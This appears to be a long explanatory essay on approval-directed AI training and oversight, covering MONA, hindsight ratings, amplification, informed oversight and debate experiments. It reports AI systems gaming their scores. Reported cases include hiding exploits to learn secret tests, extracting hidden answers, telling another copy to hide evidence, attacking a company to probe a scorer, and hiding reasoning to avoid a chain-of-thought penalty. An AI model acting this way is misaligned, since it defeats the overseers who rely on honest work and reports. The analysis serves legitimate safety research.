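| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that mostly fails has little chance to hack. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Heath thinks the agent might learn the task or rediscover the hack with more training. The pilot does show that even on a 4 × 4 grid, ratings may not be accurate enough to train a useful agent.

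### What a designer gives up

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacking. In the coding task, the agent could still write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. MONA also doesn't prevent sycophancy in a single reply. The researchers argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, and they recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. That may be a severe limit for a very capable agent, which could do serious damage in one short step.

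The other drawback is that the agent may miss good plans that people wouldn't recognise. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer asked to rate the move in advance would probably have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

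AlphaGo could safely learn from results because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the score only approximates what people want, a high-scoring plan that the overseer doesn't understand may be a discovery like move 37, or it may exploit a fault in the score. The overseer often can't tell which. Using MONA means giving up both kinds of plan, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the bad ones could do.

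The researchers judged in 2025 that the damage was still limited and advised against training the systems of that time with MONA. They recommended more monitoring for reward hacking first, unless a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

Monitoring can fail as Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector did, because ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. The MONA researchers imagine an agent that sends ransomware to make money and learns to compress the malicious code so that the company's scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no such reason to compress the code, because compression doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

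### The case for showing raters the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend almost the opposite. They propose showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating, because they think training on human feedback goes wrong by relying on foresight. A person who rates advice right after receiving it has to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. An AI system can therefore earn higher ratings by making people too optimistic.

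In their main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who couldn't see all the features of the products. A larger language model played the customers, simulated what happened after each purchase, and supplied the ratings. The researchers counted the true value of the advice as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a required feature. If the product was suitable, the value was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

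When the chatbot learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true value fell below zero. When it learned from ratings given after the simulated outcome, both rose. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two had it, while the one trained on later ratings admitted that none did.

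The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for hallucination, the tendency to invent facts, it raised a model's average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left the score at 0.43.

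This is strong evidence that a rater's foresight can be a poor target. The chatbot that lies about the television misleads the rater within a single step, which MONA's theorem does not rule out. *MONA* argues that hindsight addresses this problem but invites multi-step hacks, as the frozen decision-maker did. The researchers would rather keep foresight and use other methods against single-step hacks, at least for future systems more capable than people.

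The two experiments differ in whether the result was easy to judge. A customer can check a television's specifications to see whether it has 8K resolution, and the chatbot's advice can't change that. Liang and colleagues also keep the simulation separate from the conversation, so the chatbot can't make the outcome sound better than it was. In the loan task, the score for the result was wrong because it rewarded decisions that tracked nationality, and looking at more results would only have reinforced the fault. Hindsight is therefore attractive when people can judge a result more reliably than the step that led to it, but dangerous when a long plan can make a bad result look good. Liang and colleagues tested brief consultations, and they accept that complex, multi-stage processes may need more elaborate simulations.

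### Score-gaming in June 2026

The advice to rely on monitoring was based on the assumption that developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found frequent cheating but also some reason for reassurance. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For this model, the estimate depended mainly on how METR scored attempts to cheat.

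| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had previously tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI, in its documentation for the model, also acknowledges instances of cheating.

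The exploits in the intermediate submissions resemble a multi-step hack, because revealing the tests helps only if the model later uses what it learns. But METR doesn't trace the cheating to training on results, and it notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Its findings show that capable models still game their scores, though not that MONA would have prevented it.

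METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model and not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

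METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far less tendency to cheat, because training might have taught it to evade detection. OpenAI has already shared incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says an outside test before release can't establish whether a model has stopped cheating or has become better at hiding it, because telling the difference would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

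## Whether the overseer can judge what the agent knows

Approval-directed agents, like agents trained with MONA, miss good plans whose merit the overseer can't see. According to *Approval directed agents*, the quality of the agent's decisions is limited by the less capable of the agent and its overseer, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both.

Suppose Arthur plays chess on Hugh's behalf and is much the better player. It is considering three moves.

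| Move | Chance of winning, by Arthur's reckoning | Rating Hugh would give after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the queen for an attack that wins eleven moves later | 90% | 0.10 |
| Move a rook to a better square | 60% | 0.65 |
| Win a pawn and fall into a trap | 25% | 0.80 |

A goal-directed Arthur would give up the queen. The approval-directed Arthur wins the pawn instead, because Hugh would notice the lost queen but miss the attack. Arthur has spotted the trap, but Hugh hasn't, and Arthur chooses by the rating it predicts Hugh would give. Christiano's remark that an action must look good to both therefore gives Arthur's judgment slightly too much weight. Arthur's knowledge improves its choice only if the Hugh whose rating it predicts has that knowledge too.

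One of Christiano's three biggest concerns in 2014 was whether an approval-directed agent would generally be as useful as a goal-directed one, or would need an extremely powerful overseer. He was cautiously optimistic and suggested several ways to make the overseer a better judge.

### Time, small steps and tools

Hypothetical reflection gives Hugh far longer to think about each move than he would have in a game, but the time needed grows quickly with how far ahead he looks. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so someone who checks every possibility needs about 30 times as long to look one turn further ahead, and a thousand times as much thought adds only about two turns. Good players ignore most possibilities, so extra time helps them more than this, but Hugh might still never find the attack.

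Christiano also suggested that Hugh could rate Arthur's internal steps instead of its final move. Arthur might ask whether to look at captures first, or whether to abandon a line that loses a rook. Hugh can judge such questions easily. The result of billions of these small steps can be much cleverer than Hugh, and Arthur might find the queen sacrifice through a search that Hugh could never follow as a whole. Christiano sees it as an advantage that such a system may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand.

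This works only if Arthur's thinking divides into steps that mean something to Hugh. Older chess programs followed rules that a person could have approved one by one. Modern ones evaluate positions with neural networks, and nobody can usefully rate a single multiplication inside a network. Even when Hugh can judge every step, he may not like the combined result. For example, he might hand over ten small tasks and lose track of his accounts.

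Tools can help Hugh in two ways. If a chess program gives the sacrifice a 90% chance of winning, he can copy that number into his rating, and Arthur will play the move. Hugh's approval then adds nothing to the program's estimate. This is harmless in chess, where everyone agrees on what winning means, but for a business plan it would carry the same danger as rating a checklist by a prediction market. If Hugh instead uses the program to study the attack move by move, with the reply to each defence he tries, his own judgement improves.

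### Agents that help to oversee their successors

The agent, Arthur, may be the most capable assistant available to the overseer, Hugh. Christiano proposed that Arthur could advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer or while he rates actions, or could oversee its own successor. Designers could repeat this process, known as approval-directed bootstrapping, until the agent is limited by the available technology rather than by the overseer's ability.

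For example, a 40-page supply contract might contain two clauses that are harmless separately but not together. Clause 9 requires the studio to pay six months in advance, and clause 31 bars it from recovering advance payments if the supplier goes bankrupt. Hugh reads the contract alone, misses the connection and rates the contract 0.95.

1. The first Arthur can only answer simple questions about a single page. Hugh trained it on answers that he could check by reading the page. He now gives each page to a separate copy and asks what it could cost the studio if the supplier failed. Two of the answers reveal the danger, and he rates the contract 0.1. The designer trains a second Arthur on ratings that Hugh makes in this way, and it learns to spot such dangers in whole contracts.
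2. Hugh next has to rate a plan for a new office that depends on twelve contracts. He gives each contract to a copy of the second Arthur. Their reports show that four suppliers could all fail if one bank did, so he marks the plan down. The designer trains a third Arthur on ratings of plans like this one.

The designer doesn't have to schedule these rounds. Christiano pointed out that if Hugh may consult Arthur whenever he rates an action, and oversees those consultations in the same way, the rule defines every round. Arthur is a poor assistant at first, and Hugh's ratings improve as Arthur learns. *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a procedure of this kind, in which the operator may call on further agents while she scores a proposal.

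Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares bootstrapping by approval with bootstrapping by imitation. He writes Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with the help of a model M. Developers can train M on Amp(M) in two ways:

imitative amplification: M learns to give the answer that Amp(M) would give

approval-based amplification: M learns to give the answer that Amp(M) would rate highest

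With unlimited training, imitation produces the equivalent of an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". All the thinking in this tree is human, so Hubinger hopes that careful choice and instruction of the people could make it safe. Training on approval produces a tree with a model between each person and the next. Hugh consults a model that has learned to win the approval of an earlier Hugh, who consulted an older model trained the same way. Any of these models could have learned to please its judge without being right, so Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that the whole tree pursues what people want.

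Approval may still produce more capable systems than imitation. If people recognise good ideas more easily than they have them, an approval-trained model can offer arguments that no person in the imitative tree would have thought of, though some may merely sound good. Hubinger notes that if bad ideas take a long time to fail, approval-based amplification will at first seem more useful than it is. Developers could define approval as closeness to the answer the person would have given before seeing the model's answer. That can restore the all-human tree, but it gives up the benefit of recognising better ideas.

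### Knowing what the agent knows

Making Hugh cleverer than Arthur at every round isn't enough. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that oversees a weak agent A. B wants A to maximise U, and rewards each action y with its own estimate, B(y). A has the right incentive if B's estimate is efficient relative to A, which means that A can't predict in which direction the estimate is wrong:

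E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)]

where E_A is the average according to A's beliefs. The equation can fail even when B is the better reasoner, because A may know one relevant fact that B doesn't. Arbital calls this a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents.

Suppose Arthur designs two logos for a client. The second closely copies a registered trademark that Arthur saw during training but Hugh has never seen.

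| Logo | Hugh's rating | Rating if Hugh knew what Arthur knows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Copied | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Arthur still proposes the copy even if Hugh is a far better designer. Giving Hugh every image from Arthur's training wouldn't solve the problem, because he couldn't learn from millions of images what Arthur learned from them. Hugh needs a way to find out everything Arthur knows that bears on how good the action is, but he doesn't need to understand the rest of Arthur's workings.

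Hugh could refuse to approve anything he doesn't understand. Arthur would then be safer but less useful, since it might know from thousands of past cases that a plan will succeed without being able to show Hugh why. If Hugh instead approved such plans because earlier ones had worked, Arthur could again benefit from faults that only it knew about.

Christiano raised the possibility of adding a bonus to Arthur's score for an informative explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. If the bonus is 0.1, the original logo with an explanation scores 0.80, while the copy scores 0.15 with an honest explanation and 0.85 without one, so Arthur submits the copy without explaining it. Any bonus above 0.15 would make the original logo score highest, but the designer can't know how large the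 bonus must be without knowing what Arthur might hide. A very large bonus would favour actions that are easy to explain over actions that are good.

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that many different actions may get a high rating. If some of them are bad, an agent that chooses arbitrarily among them will sometimes choose a bad one, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. This problem would disappear if the ratings had a single peak and everything very different from it scored lower, but ratings of logos, for example, are unlikely to have that shape.

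### How far the chain can go

Assistants help Hugh only to the extent that they notice different things and report them honestly. Suppose each of five assistants would miss a danger 20% of the time. All five would miss it in one contract out of 3,125 if their mistakes were independent, but in one out of five if they were copies of one model with the same blind spot. They might also share a preference that they had learned to hide. One critic of using each generation of AI to judge the next expects each new system to be at most as well aligned as the one before it, and probably less.

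Small errors also accumulate. If an assistant's answer about a single page is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, all 40 answers will be right for only 67% of contracts. Hugh can recheck answers that look odd, but that only helps if the wrong answers are among them.

Yudkowsky and Byrnes both doubt that such chains would become very capable. The contract was an easy case because its danger could be split into two facts, each on one page. According to Hubinger, amplification by imitation can match other methods if a person can always break a hard task into easier ones, but fails if the task requires flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. With approval instead of imitation, the model may have the insight, but Hugh and his assistants still have to recognise it as good, so Demski's difficulty about concepts the overseer has never heard of applies here too.

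### The cost of asking people

One critic argued that act-based agents' dependence on people would probably make them significantly weaker than other AI systems in at least one crucial area of competition. Christiano agreed that an imitator would be at a disadvantage by default, but he saw no reason why an approval-directed agent would fall far behind one trained by reinforcement learning. He hoped designers could gather the necessary feedback in advance. If the agent still needed some while it worked, he thought an overhead of less than 1% would be tolerable.

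An overseer who needs a lot of computing power can fit within that budget by rating few enough actions. Suppose Hugh and his assistants use ten times as much computing power to judge an action as Arthur uses to choose it. Judging every action would multiply the total computing power by eleven, but judging one in 1,000 would add only 1%. Arthur would have to predict the other ratings. Another critic worried that an agent consulting a detailed model of such an overseer would make worse choices than an agent with a simple reward function, because it could test fewer actions in the same time.

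Yudkowsky favoured a different design, which he called a genie. It takes short-term orders from real people, describes the large effects it expects so that they can check them, and then carries out the order. Christiano thought this design would be at a greater disadvantage than an approval-directed agent. Suppose a decision needs ten human instructions, and before giving each one, people consult AI systems that need ten instructions of their own. Three levels of this would take 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 instructions. Christiano would have the system predict most of them and ask a real person only occasionally. If it asked for one in 100, people would give about 11.

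Yudkowsky replied that predicting people this well might be much harder than a task like making a burrito without unnecessary side effects. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that the person will say "red" about the tenth. But the tenth contains white balls, so the prediction is absurd to the person.

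Christiano also worried about errors that are each reasonable but disastrous together. Suppose Hugh has a 1% chance of raising a crucial objection in each round of a project. A system that always predicts his most likely response will predict silence every time, yet over 100 rounds the real Hugh would have a 63% chance of objecting at least once. Christiano suggested training a classifier to identify instructions that a person would have even a 1% chance of vigorously opposing. This deals with rare objections that the system can foresee, but it doesn't solve the problem of the tenth barrel.

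### Experiments with assisted judges

Researchers have started to measure how much assistance improves judges' evaluations. The four experiments below, from 2025 and 2026, tested whether judges could check answers, but did not have anyone rate a proposed action by how well it would turn out.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants could question a chatbot they knew was usually right. They were 55% accurate before talking to it and 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its first answer. Half of them also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, which didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy but seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong. In a second study, people who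 researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

The chatbot in the first study ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. The comparison with accepting the model's answer still matters. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

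Debate gives the judge two opposing advisers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some participants questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong claim half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the true claim.

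| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people were statistically significant, but an accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% they could get by tossing a coin. People who read a debate also started with lower accuracy than those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. The results for AI judges varied by model, and the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

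The experiment also provides evidence about assistants that share faults. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges true beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss the debate in panels of seven. In panels of copies of one model, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Hugh would therefore probably do better consulting a mixed group of assistants than seven copies of Arthur.

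A single critic may be enough to help a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In some runs, the judge also heard from a critic, which was free to agree with the solution. The critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

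The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat these differences as a hypothesis about why the critic helped, because they had only five pairings.

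In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic still helps when a model trains on the judge's verdicts, which is closer to Arthur's situation. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker model with fixed weights judged the solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

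Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near that peak, which matters more because a designer who can't measure accuracy can't tell when to stop training.

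The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. That is enough to point out the connection between clauses 9 and 31, but might not be enough to explain what is wrong with a plan that depends on twelve contracts.

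Arthur's actions are also harder to check than these answers. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. If a critic warns that a letter will offend a client, Hugh has nothing similar to work through. Researchers testing assisted ratings of actions would also have no answer key to compare the ratings with.

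## What training on approval produces inside the agent

Even if Hugh and his assistants could judge every action correctly, rewarding Arthur for approved actions wouldn't determine how Arthur chooses them. Arthur might take an action because it predicts that Hugh would approve, or because approved actions happen to serve another of its goals. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano asked whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without creating goal-directed behaviour inside it. He thought this was probably the most important question for later research, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

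### Scoring a thought

Before it acts, Arthur makes many internal decisions, such as which file to read or which calculation to run. *Abstract approval-direction* considers two standards for them. Arthur could choose every internal decision for its effect on the final action a, so that a decision counts as good if it leads to a high V(a). Or each internal decision i could have its own approval function, Vᵢ, which ranks the options as Hugh would rank them. If d is an option for decision i, the rules are

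judged by the final action: argmax_d E[V(a) | d]

judged as a step: argmax_d Vᵢ(d)

Suppose Arthur has to quote a client a price for a brochure and can run one of three calculations first.

| Calculation | Expected rating of the resulting quotation | Rating Hugh would give the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the hours and costs of similar jobs | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Copy the price of the last brochure | 0.65 | 0.50 |
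| Search Hugh's old ratings for mistakes he keeps making | 0.93 | 0.05 |

If Arthur judges the calculations by V(a), it searches for Hugh's mistakes. It might find that he always forgets printing costs, and then write a quotation that only looks profitable. If it uses Vᵢ instead, it adds up the hours and costs. Hugh would miss the error in the quotation because it is his own, but he can tell that Arthur is searching for his mistakes and reject the search without knowing which ones it would find.

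Christiano preferred Vᵢ wherever designers could implement it. An agent that maximised Hugh's approval might find and take actions he wrongly rates highly. If the agent's internal steps also followed his approval, it wouldn't try to exploit his errors, though it could still make use of one by accident.

Christiano's argument assumes that Hugh is coherent, meaning that steps he approves of add up to behaviour he approves of. This might be false, because Hugh could approve of rounding down each cost for a loyal client and of promising a fixed price, but be appalled by the resulting quotation if it loses money.

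One reader of the 2014 essay couldn't see how internal approval would avoid errors in Hugh's ratings instead of moving them down a level. The brochure example shows that the reader was partly right. If Arthur proposed studying which quotations Hugh has liked, Hugh would approve, since Arthur has to learn his tastes somehow. But the study would also teach Arthur that Hugh likes quotations that leave out printing costs. So Vᵢ can rule out a deliberate search for Hugh's mistakes, but Arthur may still learn them while learning what he wants.

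Hugh also has to understand a step to rate it. Christiano suggested giving him enough time and resources to follow Arthur's thoughts, or letting several imagined Hughs keep one another informed as the thoughts develop. Hugh could also approve only those changes to Arthur that keep its thinking understandable.

### Where the asking stops

A computer processor copies numbers between registers, its smallest storage slots. If Arthur had to work out whether Hugh would approve of each copy, it would have to copy more numbers to find out, and those copies would need approval too, so it would never finish. Christiano accepts that approval-direction makes no sense at this level, but he points out that the same is true of goal-direction. A chess program copies a number because that is the next instruction, not because it has worked out that the copy will help it win.

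Christiano's answer is that Arthur can follow heuristics Hugh approves of instead of considering Hugh's approval directly. Hugh might approve of the rule "look up three similar jobs before quoting a price", and Arthur could then follow it without thinking about Hugh. As Arthur used and refined such rules, its behaviour as a whole would amount to doing what Hugh approves of. Christiano expected that in many cases, perhaps most, a goal-directed agent would use the same heuristics. The difference would be in how the designer thinks about the whole system and which properties she tries to preserve as she builds it.

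This stops the regress, but it makes a great deal depend on where the heuristics come from. When a programmer writes a rule, Hugh can ask her why. In a neural network, training produces the rules and nobody approves them one by one. The usual method, backpropagation, works out how much each adjustable number w in the network affected the final score, and changes it in the direction that would have raised the score:

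change in w ∝ ∂(score) / ∂w

Christiano says one can read such algorithms as simple heuristics about how Vᵢ relates to V. In effect, they treat an internal step as good if it raised the final score. He warns that these heuristics may be too crude to capture what Hugh thinks of the steps, in which case designers end up judging everything by V. Backpropagation would strengthen the search for Hugh's mistakes, because that search led to a rating of 0.93.

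Christiano's reassurance that bad actions would score badly holds for faults Hugh would notice in the finished action, but the search for Hugh's mistakes is dangerous because it finds actions with faults he would miss.

In his later work on concrete training schemes, Christiano asked whether user feedback could directly adjust a system's internal processes, and whether builders could put strategic reasoning into separate modules that must meet extra requirements. He admitted it wasn't clear how anyone would analyse a system made of approval-directed parts, or how the properties of the parts would relate to those of the whole.

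### Selecting an agent by its behaviour

Christiano originally gave three reasons why a black-box search, which selects agents only by their behaviour, probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent:

1. There is too little data on what people approve of.
2. The designer has no control over what happens inside the agent. She should expect it to pursue a goal, namely whatever measure of "approval-directedness" she used to select it.
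3. An agent that earns the most approval in test cases needn't do so elsewhere.

To illustrate the last point, he compared such agents with people. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but they don't reliably try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex and status, which used to lead to descendants, and they still want these things when they use contraception.

Arthur might turn out the same way. Suppose that in every training case, the message Hugh rated highest was also the one that kept the client happiest. An Arthur that cares about Hugh's approval would then get the same training scores as one that cares about pleasing clients, so the designer can't tell from the scores which one they have. But the two will behave differently if a client later offers Arthur a bribe to reveal Hugh's lowest price.

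Christiano noted that a shortage of data and, especially, a failure to generalise would also be problems for anyone using black-box search to build an agent with a particular goal, so he didn't count them against approval-direction. He also thought developers were unlikely to build whole agents this way, and expected them to use black-box search mainly for components, such as a network that recognises objects.

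After he changed his mind about black-box search and gradient descent, his main priority became either to make them produce approval-directed agents or to understand exactly what prevented it. He didn't say which of his three reasons had stopped convincing him. The change matters because developers now produce most of a language model's behaviour by gradient descent. If he had been right the first time, approval-direction would be of little use to them.

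### Goal-seeking inside a predictor

Even if Arthur really does choose by predicted approval, Arthur must still predict Hugh, who has goals. A critic whom IssaRice quotes argues that a system able to predict people must contain some machinery for pursuing goals. For example, to predict how Hugh would rate a contract, Arthur might model him as a fairly rational person who wants the studio to survive, and work out what that person would conclude. Arthur would then contain a calculation that searches for ways to keep the studio in business.

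This calculation does no harm as long as Arthur uses the answer only as a prediction. A detective can work out how a burglar would get into a house without deciding to rob it. But the critic worries that if a predictor simulates goal-seeking agents in enough detail, those agents might try to break out of the system.

IssaRice raises a related worry that the best way to find the action with the highest approval may involve creating goal-seekers inside the agent. These could eventually overpower the part that chooses actions by approval, which would make approval-direction unstable in the long run. Cohen and Hutter judged a similar takeover implausible in systems that imitate people, but they didn't examine agents that search for high ratings.

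Christiano's main reply is again to make the internal decisions approval-directed. Hugh could disapprove of running a detailed simulation of someone hostile, just as he could disapprove of a search for his own mistakes. IssaRice adds that designers could use methods that improve a system's worst behaviour instead of its average. Christiano's reply is strongest if someone built Arthur from parts with known purposes. If gradient descent produced the predictor, Hugh would have to find out that it contained a simulation before he could disapprove of it.

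### Short-sighted training and far-sighted agents

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that training an agent on the approval of one action at a time doesn't necessarily stop it from planning further ahead. Suppose a designer knows the perfect long-term reward. The best approval she can give an action is the total reward that would follow from it if the agent continued as well as possible. An agent that learns to predict this approval has to work out where its actions lead. Training would therefore favour long-term planning just as much as if she had used the long-term reward directly.

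Ngo also showed that any approval function has an equivalent long-term reward. Write M(s, a) for the approval of action a in situation s, and s′ for the situation that follows. Let γ, a number below 1, be the weight the agent gives to each later step relative to the one before it. The equivalent reward is

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

Suppose Arthur can draft a quotation carefully or carelessly and must then send it in a message. Let γ be 0.9. Sending the message is the last action, so its reward equals its approval.

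| Draft | Approval of the draft | Best approval available for the message | Equivalent reward for the draft | Long-term total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 − 0.81 = −0.01 | −0.01 + 0.81 = 0.80 |
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 | −0.15 + 0.45 = 0.30 |

The long-term totals of R equal the approvals M, so a far-sighted agent trained on R would prefer the same draft as a short-sighted one trained on M. A designer couldn't tell the two agents apart by their behavior alone. The equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training process. Uesato and colleagues designed decoupled approval for cases where it can.

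Alex Turner thought this argument would apply equally to agents that don't seek power. If a designer gave every action a random score, some long-term reward would match those scores too, but an agent that followed the scores would behave randomly and wouldn't seek power. To show that approval-trained agents are dangerous, a critic needs to make some claim about how people actually approve of things.

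Rohin Shah agreed with Ngo that short-sighted training isn't particularly likely to produce short-sighted thinking. He still defended the training because he thought small errors in approval were unlikely to reward a catastrophe, whereas small errors in a long-term reward often could. For example, if Arthur began to seize resources to win more clients, Hugh would see it and disapprove.

Ngo answered that Hugh can't train a competent agent unless he rates actions by their consequences, and that Hugh would then reward Arthur for gaining useful resources. Ngo also imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the opening paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book in detail, and the propaganda he imagines influences him to rate the opening more highly. Ngo allowed that the supervisor's predictions might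 be too vague to influence him this way, but thought they would then also be too vague to train the agent on ambitious work.

They eventually agreed that their main disagreement was about whether people can rate actions without estimating consequences. Shah thought people plausibly could when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. He observed that people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and that most reject, without adding up the results, killing one person to give organs to five.

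Ngo also doubted Uesato and colleagues' reason for short-sighted training, which was to remove the incentive to tamper. He expected even basic precautions to make tampering hard to stumble on, so an agent that managed it would already have wanted to. Designers would need to stop that intention from forming, and he didn't think short-sighted training would help much. MONA's designers accept part of this. Their method removes a reason to plan multi-step hacks, but a model that has acquired a character of its own may pursue hacks that its training never rewarded.

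Approval training may still produce agents that choose by approval. Ngo said that nobody had yet properly specified what such thinking would look like in an AI, and that he would be excited to see someone do so. Byrnes's account of pride gives a human example of imagined approval shaping a plan, though pride develops very differently from the way approval training shapes an AI.

### Agents that think about their scorers

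If training on scores tends to produce agents that care about scores, capable agents might take an interest in how their scorers work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had earlier reported OpenAI's first account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions. Either motive could explain the break-in, so an observer couldn't have told which was right from the agents' actions alone.

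The finding supports the sceptics, because agents that only wanted to do what their developers approved of would have had no reason to attack anyone. It is weaker evidence about approval-direction, because the scorer was an automatic part of a test and the agents weren't trained by Christiano's method. We also can't tell from a motive that appears during a test which part of training produced it. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate that question systematically, ideally with independent researchers.

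### Rating written thoughts

Hugh couldn't rate the internal steps of the neural networks of 2014, but today's reasoning models write out the steps that lead to an answer, called a chain of thought. A designer could show each step to Hugh, or to a model that predicts his ratings, and train Arthur on the ratings. This looks like a direct way to implement Vᵢ.

The difficulty is that Hugh would be rating what Arthur writes about a step. Suppose the designer sets Arthur's reward to the quotation's rating, minus 1 whenever the written reasoning contains a search for Hugh's mistakes.

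| What Arthur does | Rating of the quotation | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up hours and costs | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Searches for Hugh's mistakes and writes this down | 0.93 | 1 | −0.07 |
| Searches for Hugh's mistakes and leaves this out | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |

With the penalty, adding up the costs scores higher than an open search, but a hidden search scores higher than either. If Arthur finds a way to search without writing it down, training will reinforce that, and the designer will have made the search harder to notice without removing it.

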